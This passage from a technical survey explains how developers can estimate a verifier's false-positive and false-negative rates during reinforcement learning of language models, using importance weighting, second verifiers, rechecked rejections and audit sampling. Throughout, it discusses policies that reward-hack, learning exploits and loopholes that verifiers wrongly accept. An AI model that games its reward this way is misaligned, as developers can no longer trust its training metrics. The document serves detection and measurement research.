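Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this failure. Suppose the reweighted sample is used to estimate the share of the current policy's outputs whose weight is below some level. If the sample is about 400 times smaller than exp(KL), then there is a level for which the self-normalised estimate is exactly 100% at least 95% of the time, even if the true share is near zero. The sample's variance does little to reveal the error, because the large weights that would raise it are missing too.

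The developer can check for missing answers in three other ways. The first is to average the weights before normalisation. The average should be about 1, and in the example it is 0.7. This check is coarse when weights vary. In the selection example the average has a standard error of about 0.05, so a trick used in 5% of current answers could easily go unnoticed. The second is to compare the reweighted acceptance rate with the actual rate, which the training log already records. In the example the reweighted rate is 22% and the actual rate is 45%. The third is to calculate weights for recent rollouts. Answers that use the trick would have weights of about 30,000, far above any in the labelled sample. The Wordle author used a similar measure, the share of a policy's guesses that the old policy made almost only by random exploration. This share was at most 5% for the benign policies and 15–16%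 for the hacking ones.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found poor coverage in ordinary language-model outputs. It compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, with GPT-5 as the reference. With raw weights, some effective sample sizes were below 1% of the outputs. Stabilising the weights raised those sample sizes above 80%, but the reweighted estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

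To explain this, Landesberg and Narayan measured how many old outputs were typical of each new policy. They counted an output as typical if its average log-probability per token fell within the range covering 90% of the new policy's own outputs. For policies that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19–49% of the old outputs were typical. They recommend relying on old outputs only if at least 70% of them are typical.

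They also found a problem with the probabilities. One policy was a copy of the old one, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was only 26%. A developer can run the same check by reweighting the old policy's outputs to the old policy itself before comparing it with other policies.

### Clipping and flattening the weights

The simplest remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. In the selection example, a maximum of 2 raises the effective number of wrong answers from 145 to 273 but lowers the estimated false-positive rate from 51% to 35%. The estimate looks more precise but has moved towards the outdated 5%, because clipping reduces the weight of the answers that have become much more common.

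Flattening raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 sets them all to 1, which is the same as not reweighting. With a power of 0.5, the estimated false-positive rate in the example is 19%.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used flattened weights to retrain a reward model during a run. They sampled 278,496 pairs of responses from a fine-tuned starting model, and a large reward model, instead of human judges, chose the better response in each pair. They trained a smaller reward model on these choices and optimised the policy against it. After every 100,000 training samples, they reweighted the original pairs towards the current policy, retrained the reward model and resumed optimising the policy. Each pair's weight was the product of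 its two responses' weights.

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the share of responses that the large reward model preferred to a reference response:

| Task and policy | Standard training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
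| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three random seeds, and each of the other rows is from one seed. Retraining required no new labels and increased the running time for Pythia 1B from 549 to 653 minutes.

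These gains are weak evidence about importance weighting, however, because the group raised the weights to the power of 0.001. That turns a raw weight of one million into 1.014, so every pair counted almost equally. The group had little choice, because their plots extend to about 80 nats, and even at 20 nats a developer would need roughly 485 million labels for one effective label without this flattening.

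The method also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the starting policy. In a single-seed comparison with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7% after two retrainings. The new penalty therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they don't show whether the weighting contributed to the rest of the gain.

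The clearest support for weighting comes from their toy problem, in which an action is a point in two dimensions and the weights were not flattened. The first reward model became less accurate as the policy moved, and retraining with the weights made it more accurate near the current policy. Their theoretical error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight doubles, the developer needs four times as many labels to keep the bound's sampling term constant.

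### Weights based on a few features

Much of the variation in full-answer weights comes from wording unrelated to correctness. A developer can instead base the weights on how often a few relevant features, such as the verdict, length, notation or a particular phrase, appear in old and new outputs. All outputs with the same features then get the same weight, so the weights vary less.

In the selection example, the verdict is the only feature needed, and the weights, 3.86 and 0.19, can be computed from the old and new acceptance rates alone. This works because selection on one prompt doesn't change the mix of answers within the accepted or rejected group.

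However, the developer has to choose the right features. In the earlier example of a spreading habit, wrong answers that the verifier accepted gained an extra factor of 3. Weights based only on the verdict would give estimates of 82% for precision and 59% for the false-positive rate, but the true values are 60% and 76%. Adding the habit as a feature corrects both estimates if the old sample contains labelled examples of the habit.

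With several features, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish old outputs from new ones. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, then

weight = probability that the output is new ÷ probability that the output is old

An output that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4. Estimating the ratio directly avoids the harder task of estimating the two distributions separately. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* points out that dividing two separate estimates tends to work poorly. But if the classifier has too many features, it can separate old from new almost perfectly, and the weights become extreme again.

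One can also calculate weights from the reward, using the factor e^(reward/β) from the optimum of KL-penalised training. Higuchi and colleagues analyse reward models fitted with these weights and find that the models are harder to learn when β is smaller, which means stronger optimisation. Using an imperfect reward model to set the weights adds further error.

If old and new outputs hardly overlap even in their main features, ratios are of little use. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a reward model to represent labelled and unlabelled outputs so similarly that a second network could not tell them apart. They bound the error on the unlabelled outputs by the error on the labelled ones plus a term that grows with the distance between the two sets. Using this method to transfer English preference labels to Korean, Thai and Chinese raised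 average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. They did not test it on a changing policy, where it could fail if an exploit closely resembles a good answer.

### Using intermediate checkpoints

Suppose the current policy is 5 nats from the starting one, so 2,000 old labels are worth less than one new label. Reweighting through intermediate checkpoints doesn't help if the weights come from exact log-probabilities, because the intermediate probabilities cancel. It can help if a classifier estimates the weights, because neighbouring checkpoints overlap more and their ratios are easier to estimate. But the errors multiply, so if each of ten successive ratios is 10% too high, their product is 2.6 times the correct value.

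Labels from an intermediate checkpoint are much more useful. If the policy has moved steadily in one direction and the log-weights are normal, the divergence grows with the square of the distance the policy has moved. A checkpoint halfway along is therefore 1.25 nats from the current policy, and 2,000 labels from it are about as informative as 164 from the current policy. If the changes before and after that checkpoint are unrelated, the divergence is 2.5 nats and the 2,000 labels are about as informative as 13.

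The developer can also pool labels from different policies and weight each output by its probability under the current policy divided by its average probability under the pool. If 200 of 2,000 labels come from the current policy, no weight can exceed 10 and the effective sample size can't fall much below 200. Unlike clipping, this limit introduces no systematic bias. Ackermann and colleagues used a similar formula, but all their labels came from the starting policy, so the formula biased their weights.

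### Predicting errors and correcting the prediction

Generating new outputs is cheap, and the expensive step is labelling them. A developer can therefore train a model on the old labels to predict whether an accepted answer is wrong, apply it to many current outputs, and use a few new labels to correct the result:

estimate = average prediction on many current outputs + average of (label − prediction) on a few labelled ones

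Suppose the model predicts an error in 10% of 10,000 accepted answers. In a random sample of 200 of them, it predicts 11% but the reference labels show 19%. The correction is 8 points, so the estimate is 18%. A poor model doesn't bias this estimate, but the developer needs more labels than with a good one. If the predictions explain half of the variation in the labels, the developer needs about half as many labels for the same precision as they would without the model.

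The correction can also come from old labels, reweighted to match the current policy. This version is called doubly robust because it remains valid if either the predictions or the weights are right. It brought no benefit in Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, where it ranked 94.1% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for predictions on new outputs alone, because with so little overlap the weights mostly added noise.

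Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the predictions against a small labelled sample from each new policy. They calibrated a judge's scores on the old policy's outputs, then tested whether the average difference between label and prediction was zero on outputs from other policies. The calibration held for a copy of the old policy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt, but the predictions overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31.

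## Estimating errors from unlabelled outputs

The training log already records the acceptance rate at every step. This rate depends on the success rate and both error rates, so if the error rates stay constant, a developer could use it to estimate the current precision without labelling new outputs. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. However, reinforcement learning tends to change the error rates.

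### Solving for the success rate

With a for the acceptance rate, s for the success rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the earlier formula for the acceptance rate becomes

a = r × s + f × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (a − f) ÷ (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for model judges. The developer takes r and f from an old audit and the acceptance rate a from the log, estimates the success rate s, and then calculates precision as r × s ÷ a. Under label shift, with the usual r of 0.90 and f of 0.05, an acceptance rate of 47.5% correctly implies a success rate of 50% and a precision of 94.7%.

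*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the idea to any number of classes, such as correct, partly correct and wrong. The old audit supplies a confusion matrix, which lists how often the judge gives each verdict to answers in each true class. The developer uses its inverse to convert the current shares of verdicts into shares of true classes. The judge may be biased or inaccurate as long as the matrix has an inverse, which with two classes requires only that r and f differ.

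Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) reach a similar estimate iteratively. The developer starts from the old success rate, calculates the probability that each output is correct given its verdict, and averages these probabilities to get a new success rate. The new rate changes the probabilities, so the developer repeats the calculation until the success rate settles.

The denominator r − f is Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when J is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives conditions for its large-sample distribution. If the old audit contained m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers and the log covers n new ones, the variance of s is approximately

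[a(1 − a)/n + s² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] ÷ J²

As the success rate rises, the second term dominates, so the estimate depends mostly on how well the old audit measured recall. Logging more rollouts reduces only the first term. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes both kinds of sampling error in its confidence interval and allocates calibration labels adaptively to narrow that interval.

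### Why the estimate fails during training

In the selection example, the acceptance rate rose from 22% to 85%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 94% and a precision of 99.6%. The true figures are 70% and 82%, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about fifty times the estimate. For an audit of 200 correct and 800 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 89% to 99%. It misses the true 70% because it allows for sampling error but not for a change in the error rates.

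The estimate fails because selection raises both r and f, but the formula keeps them fixed and so counts the whole rise in acceptance as a rise in the success rate.

Saerens and colleagues' procedure starts from the old success rate of 20%. Its first pass gives 70%, which is correct, but the second gives 86%, the third 90%, and the procedure settles at 94%. The first pass is correct because it uses the old precision and the old share of correct answers among rejections, and pure selection on one prompt changes neither. Later passes revise both figures to fit constant error rates, which moves the estimate away from the truth. But a developer can't just stop after one pass, because under label shift only the final estimate would be right.

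Sometimes the formula gives an impossible success rate. With a selection factor of 100, the acceptance rate reaches 97% and the estimated success rate is 108%. The estimate exceeds 100% when the acceptance rate is above the old recall, which proves, apart from sampling error, that the error rates have changed. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative when the acceptance rate is below the false-positive rate. Analysts often replace impossible values with 0 or 1, which would remove this warning from a training log.

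Estimating error rates is harder when a verifier always gives the same verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge that screened transaction agents for faults and caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, and no correction could recover the true fault rate from a reported rate of zero. The same problem arises when a verifier accepts every rollout.

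The estimator is easier to justify when nobody has optimised the outputs against the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and listed as a limitation the assumption that the rates stay constant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the corresponding assumption across different answering models. Each checkpoint is in effect a different answering model, so reusing an old calibration during training assumes that there is no drift, which is what the developer wants to find out.

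### What verdicts alone cannot distinguish

A better formula would not solve this problem. Suppose the verifier accepts 85% of answers and, to keep the algebra short, never rejects a correct one. Then

f = (0.85 − s) ÷ (1 − s)

and every success rate from 0 to 85% has a false-positive rate that fits:

| Success rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 50% | 82% |
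| 40% | 75% | 47% |
| 0% | 85% | 0% |

If recall and the false-positive rate are both unknown, the observed acceptance rate is consistent with any success rate from 0 to 100%. For example, when both are 85%, the verifier accepts 85% of answers whatever share of them is correct.

Tracking the verifier's acceptance rate over time does not show whether the policy improved or the verifier got worse. A rise in acceptance from 22% to 85% could mean that the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 94% while the error rates stayed constant, or that the success rate stayed at 20% while the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 84%.

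Moya and colleagues extend the argument to the whole training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient. They compare two cases with the same verifier, starting policy and training algorithm. Every accepted answer is correct in the first case, while some are wrong in the second. Training never uses the true labels, so any given record is equally likely in both cases. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in both, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

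We can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Moya and colleagues show that, for any method of identifying the wrong ones and any accepted answer, some set of correctness labels fits the record and makes the method wrong about that answer at least half the time. They also prove that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. Such adjustments include penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point.

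These results cover every set of correctness labels that the verifier's verdicts allow, including absurd ones. A developer who finds answers in the log consisting of a single brace knows they are wrong. But that knowledge comes from outside the log, and it helps only if the developer would recognise the kind of wrong answer the policy now gives.

The same limit applies to classifiers in general. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that identifying a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for that data. Any method therefore relies on assumptions about how the data changed. The paper's method sets a confidence threshold using labelled data, then predicts accuracy as the share of new examples whose confidence exceeds it. On several datasets, including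 image datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Using such a threshold with a model judge would be risky during training. If the policy learns to write answers that the judge accepts with high confidence, more outputs pass the threshold and the predicted accuracy rises, even if the outputs are wrong. Garg and colleagues' tests didn't cover this case, because their datasets had changed for other reasons, such as image corruption.

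### Adding a second verifier

A second verifier supplies information that the first one's verdicts lack, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the second has recall r₂ and false-positive rate f₂, and its errors are independent of the first one's once the true correctness is known. The developer runs it on the answers that the first verifier accepted and calculates

precision of the first = (share that the second also accepts − f₂) ÷ (r₂ − f₂)

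This is Rogan and Gladen's formula applied only to accepted answers. If r₂ is 0.90 and f₂ is 0.10 in the selection example, the second verifier accepts 75.5% of the answers that the first accepted, and the formula gives the true precision of 82%.

The calculation assumes that the developer already knows the second verifier's error rates and that they have not drifted. Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests when neither is a reliable reference. In one population, the two tests give four combinations of results. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only three are independent, which is too few to estimate five unknowns (two error rates for each test and the share of people who have the disease). A second population with a different disease rate adds three independent shares and only one unknown, for a total of six independent shares and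 six unknowns.

For a verifier, the two populations might be two checkpoints or two sets of prompts. Hui and Walter's model requires each test to have the same error rates in both. Drift breaks this condition between checkpoints, and Huang and colleagues found that recall can differ widely between problem sets. Using three verifiers on one checkpoint avoids the problem, because their verdicts give seven independent figures for seven unknowns.

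It doesn't avoid the need for independent errors. If errors are independent once correctness is known, the covariance between two verifiers' verdicts is

J₁ × J₂ × s × (1 − s)

so verifiers that agree more than chance would predict must be accurate. Shared mistakes also increase agreement, and the model then treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

In the example, suppose the second verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, instead of 10%. It then accepts 84.5% of all the answers the first accepted, and the estimated precision rises from 82% to 93%. If it accepts 90% of those wrong answers, the estimate is 100%. Training makes this overestimate worse when both verifiers share a weakness, because the policy moves towards the wrong answers that both accept.

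Model judges often share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. That is an average correlation of about 0.44 by the usual formula for correlated votes. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another method models the judges' shared influences. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two phrases known to fool judges. Nobody had tested either approach during reinforcement learning.

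An answer matcher and a model judge are a more promising pair than two model judges, because matchers usually make mistakes over notation, while judges are usually misled by persuasive wording. Their errors may still coincide on hard problems. The reward should also exclude the second verifier, or the policy can learn to satisfy both.

### Rechecking some of the rejections

Cai and colleagues use a second verifier to follow recall throughout a run. A rule-based answer checker sets the reward, and TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks a random 10% of the rejected answers. They call these rechecks appeals. At each step they estimate

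missed correct answers = rejections that TinyV reverses ÷ 0.10

false-negative rate = missed correct answers ÷ (missed correct answers + accepted answers)

They then smooth the result by combining 90% of the previous estimate with 10% of the new one. The smoothed rate lags the policy by about nine steps on average, which is short compared with the time over which most of the drift in published runs occurs.

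In the usual sample of 1,000 answers, the verifier rejects 780, of which 20 are correct. TinyV would recheck 78 of the rejected answers and find about two of the 20 correct ones. An estimate from a single step is therefore very noisy, but smoothing makes it about as precise as an average over 19 steps. Errors on answers to the same prompt are also correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 among eight rollouts, which means the eight together provide about as much information as 1.7 independent answers, although shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

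The method has two sources of bias. First, it counts every accepted answer as correct, which suits a strict matcher but not a verifier with false positives. In the example, it gives a false-negative rate of 20 out of 240, or 8.3%, when the true rate is 10%. Second, TinyV can wrongly reverse rejections, which matters more because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones among the rejections. If it reversed just 5% of the 760 correctly rejected answers, the estimate would rise to 21%. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV rechecked 8,255 answers and reversed about 27% of the verdicts. Its false-positive rate is unreported, so it is unclear how many of those reversals were right.

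Appeals of rejections also don't reveal false positives. To track precision, the developer would have to recheck accepted answers too, with a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

### Using the rates to correct training

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct the policy's updates. The backward correction applies Rogan and Gladen's formula to each reward:

corrected reward = (reward − f) ÷ (r − f)

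In the experiments with artificial noise, the false positive rate f was 0.1 and recall was 0.8. The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. On average, correct answers receive 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. Correct answers then have an average weight of zero, and wrong ones average −0.7 if the false-positive rate is 0.1. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and leaves correct ones alone. GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel either correction, so the method skips it and uses the corrected values directly.

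With the rule-based checker's natural errors, Cai and colleagues compared average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Checker only | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
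| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Appeals without the correction lowered accuracy for three of the four models. When measured by whether at least one of eight attempts succeeded, the full method beat the checker alone for two models and fell slightly below it for the other two.

These gains don't show that tracking the false-negative rate helped. The forward weight equals the ordinary reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update, because a policy can't make all answers more likely at once. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice because of finite batches, clipping and the KL penalty. In their test with a true rate of 0.2, accuracy barely changed as they varied the assumed rate from 0.1 to 0.3. Dropping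 the group normalisation may therefore explain much of the improvement. A run with the same weights and a fixed, arbitrary rate would help settle the question.

For the same reason, stale rates do limited damage in the forward correction. The backward correction is more sensitive to them because it divides by J. Suppose an early audit finds a recall of 0.30 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The policy then learns to avoid the format that the verifier rejects, which raises recall to 0.95. The stale correction still multiplies differences between rewards by 4, when the right factor is now 1.1. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they overestimated the error rates in this way, but held up when they underestimated them.

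A rising false-positive rate causes a different failure. In the selection example, the rate rises from 5% to 51%. With the old error rates, the corrected reward for wrong answers averages 0.54 instead of 0. Updating the rates brings that average back to 0, but each wrong answer that passes still receives about +1.01 and each one that fails about −1.06. The correction gives every accepted answer the same reward, so training still favours wrong answers that pass as much as before.

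Cai and colleagues tested a checker whose errors depended on the answer's format. It missed 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers in all of them. The untrained model scored 20.3%. Training without a correction lowered this to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, a hash of the problem and the answer determined which verdicts were flipped, so the policy had no recognisable pattern to learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit. They also cite an experiment in which the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong answer keys were based on the model's own mistakes.

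Labels for individual answers can steer training towards correct answers, which average rates cannot do. Moya and colleagues add a correction that lowers the probability of accepted answers that an audit has found wrong. They remove any part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so that the probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones. In their digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% correct answers. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them still gave 95.2%. A quarter was probably enough because nearly all the wrong answers came from copying the hint. If each wrong answer had passed for its own reason, penalising the audited ones would have discouraged the rest much less.

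## Choosing which checkpoints and outputs to label

A developer can't tell from unlabelled outputs whether a verifier's error rates have changed, so keeping the estimates current requires collecting reference labels throughout training. Because each label describes one answer to one prompt from one version of the policy, the labelled sample needs to resemble the policy's current answers. A developer who can collect only a few labels per step also has to decide how many past steps to include.

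### Stored rollouts and fresh samples

Every training step already produces answers with verdicts, so labelling a random sample of these stored rollouts requires no extra generation. It also covers the answers that the verifier rewarded during training. Egashira and colleagues measured error rates on the training rollouts because, with a fixed computing budget, generating separate answers for evaluation would have left them with far fewer training steps.

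The alternative is to load a checkpoint and sample new answers from it. This takes more compute, but the developer controls the prompts and sampling settings. The extra compute is modest if sampling is infrequent. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, sampling 300 new answers every 25 steps would add about 5% to the generation work. However, with new samples, developers can't detect a change that happens between two checkpoints until the later one, whereas stored rollouts cover every step.

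Stored rollouts are better for measuring how much reward went to wrong answers, and fresh samples are better for comparing checkpoints on equal terms. Zhang used stored rollouts to study wrongly rewarded programs and fresh samples to compare policies on held-out tasks.

With either source, the developer knows the verdicts before paying for labels, and can choose how many accepted and how many rejected answers to label. In the earlier selection example, the verifier accepts 85% of answers after training, so a simple random sample of 200 would contain only about 30 rejected ones. Labelling 100 of each kind gives a better picture of the rejections. If 18% of the accepted answers and 97% of the rejected ones are wrong, then

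false-positive rate = (0.85 × 0.18) ÷ (0.85 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.97) = 51%

The number of prompts covered matters as much as the number of labels, so labeling one answer from each of many prompts is usually better than labeling many answers from a few. Zhang classified all 2,821 stored rollouts in the main experiment that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 47.6% contained real bugs, and the rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. Because the rollouts cluster by task, the 95% interval for the share with real bugs runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. Treating the labels as independent would give about 46% to 49%, so the 2,821 classifications were only about as informative as 66 independent ones.

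### Differences in sampling settings

An audit that uses different sampling settings from training measures a different distribution of answers. Zhang trained at a temperature of 1.0 but sampled checkpoints at 0.8. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, kept the temperature at 1.0 but changed top-p, which limits each token choice to the most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to a given total. They trained with a top-p of 1.0, which allows every token, and validated with 0.6 or 0.7.

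Benchmark tests often sample with top-p below 1, but this can hide a verifier's errors. Suppose the policy starts 80% of its answers with an ordinary word and 20% with a word that begins an exploit. With top-p at 0.7, the ordinary word alone exceeds the threshold, so the exploit never appears in the audit, although it appears in a fifth of the training rollouts.

Temperature also affects precision because it changes the success rate. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the untrained Qwen model solved about 20% of the problems at the training temperature and 53% at a lower one. If the verifier's recall were 0.90 and its false-positive rate 0.05 at both temperatures, its precision would be 82% at the training temperature and 95% at the lower one. A developer who compared a training log with a validation sample generated at the lower temperature could mistake this difference for drift.

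### Prompts missing from the training log

Some training methods keep only prompts with both accepted and rejected answers. *DAPO* (2025) introduced one such filter and reports that the number of prompts whose answers all pass kept growing during training. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for biasing training towards a narrow band of moderately difficult problems.

The filter biases an audit because it removes the prompts that the policy exploits most successfully. Suppose half of the prompts have a loophole, and the verifier accepts 97% of the answers to them, all wrong. On the other half, it accepts 50%, all correct. The verifier's true precision is then 34%. In groups of eight, all the answers to a loophole prompt pass 78% of the time, and the filter drops those groups. Precision among the remaining rollouts is 73%. Storing each group before the filter acts avoids this bias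 and requires only extra disk space, because the policy has already generated the answers.

### Rollouts from older policies

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until every rollout in a batch is complete. Asynchronous training is faster because it runs generation and updates at the same time. In Li and colleagues' comparison on six GPUs, it cut the average step from 97 seconds to 26. However, a rollout may come from a policy several updates old, and a long rollout may contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

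The usual lag is small. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports about four updates for long reasoning tasks and eight for a larger model, and *Laminar* (2025) reports typically under three. If an error rate moves 5 points in 100 steps, a lag of eight steps shifts the estimate by only 0.4 points. If the error rate moves ten times as fast, the same lag shifts the estimate by 4 points.

Trying to remove the lag can do more harm than the lag does. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of rollouts from the current version passed, compared with 55.6% of those one version old. The gap almost disappeared when comparing problems of similar difficulty. The older rollouts were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens against 1,015, because long answers are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. An audit limited to the newest rollouts would therefore contain too many easy problems. Li and colleagues raise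 the same concern about training filters that reject rollouts by age alone.

The order in which answers finish can also distort a sample, especially early in a run. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), short answers finish first and dominate the first batches, so the model's training system can discard some of them. The remedy in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) is to generate several batches' worth of answers before the first update, then draw each batch from all length ranges. The imbalance isn't inevitable, since in two asynchronous runs described in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), the number of steps spent on each task stayed within two of the median.

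A developer can avoid most of this bias by choosing the audit prompts before generation starts and labelling the answers whenever they arrive, including any that the trainer later discards. Storing the policy version and log-probability of each answer, as the system in *Motif 3* (2026) does, also lets the developer measure the lag and reweight old labels if necessary.

### Repeated prompts

Egashira and colleagues trained for one epoch (one pass through the prompts), but Mahmoud and colleagues trained for five. From the second epoch on, stored rollouts answer prompts the policy has already trained on. If the answer key for a prompt is wrong, for example, the policy may learn to give the listed answer. The resulting false positives should be included in any account of which outputs were rewarded, but they may not occur on new prompts. Labeling new answers to held-out prompts shows whether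 the error extends beyond the training set.

### How many recent steps to pool

With only a few labels per step, the developer has to pool labels from several steps to get a usable estimate. A longer window contains more labels, but they are older on average. Let p be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, m the number of accepted answers labelled per step, W the window length in steps, and δ the change in p per step.

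If p moves steadily in one direction, the average label is about W/2 steps old, so the estimate is off by about δW/2. The window contains mW labels, which gives a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/(mW) if they are independent. Adding the squared bias and the variance gives

expected squared error ≈ (δW/2)² + p(1 − p)/(mW)

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the best window:

W³ = 2p(1 − p) ÷ (mδ²)

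Take p = 0.10 and two labels per step. If p moves 5 points in 100 steps, δ is 0.0005 and the best window is about 71 steps. If it moves ten times faster, the best window is about 15 steps. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for several windows:

| Window | Labels | Error at 5 points per 100 steps | Error at 50 points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
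| 5 steps | 10 | 9.5 points | 9.6 points |
| 15 steps | 30 | 5.5 points | 6.6 points |
| 30 steps | 60 | 3.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 71 steps | 142 | 3.1 points | 17.9 points |

Making the window too long is a worse mistake than making it too short. Using 15 steps when drift is slow raises the error from 3.1 to 5.5 points, but using 71 steps when drift is fast raises it from 6.6 to 17.9. The long window is also misleading because its many labels produce a narrow confidence interval around an outdated value.

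Extra labels reduce the estimation error less when the verifier's error rate is changing than when it is fixed. With the best window for each number of labels per step, m, the estimation error is proportional to 1/m^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels per step, rather than the four times needed for a fixed error rate. Part of this reduction comes from the shorter window that extra labels allow.

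### Letting the labels set the window

The formula needs δ, which the developer doesn't know. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the window from the labels themselves. Their method divides time into periods, which could be blocks of training steps, and works as follows:

1. For every k, pool the labels from the k most recent periods and calculate the share of errors.
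2. Calculate a sampling allowance for each window. For labels of 0 or 1, it is v × √(2L/n) + 8L ÷ (3(n − 1)), where n is the number of labels, v is their standard deviation and L = ln(2/α). A smaller α makes the allowance more cautious.
3. Compare each window with every shorter one. Take the difference between their error shares, subtract both sampling allowances and replace a negative result with zero. The largest result is the window's bias allowance.
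4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of the two allowances.

The comparison in step 3 detects outdated labels. If the results from a long window differ from those from a short one by more than chance would explain, the older labels probably no longer describe the policy.

As an invented example, suppose a developer collects 400 labels in each of ten periods. The share of errors is 10% in the first eight periods and 30% in the last two. With α = 0.1, the calculation gives:

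| Periods pooled | Share of errors | Sampling allowance | Bias allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.6 points | 0 | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 30.0% | 5.0 points | 0 | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 23.3% | 3.7 points | 0 | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 20.0% | 2.9 points | 2.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 14.0% | 1.5 points | 9.5 points | 11.0 points |

The method pools three periods and estimates 23%. This is much closer to the current 30% than the overall average of 14% is, but it still includes data from one outdated period.

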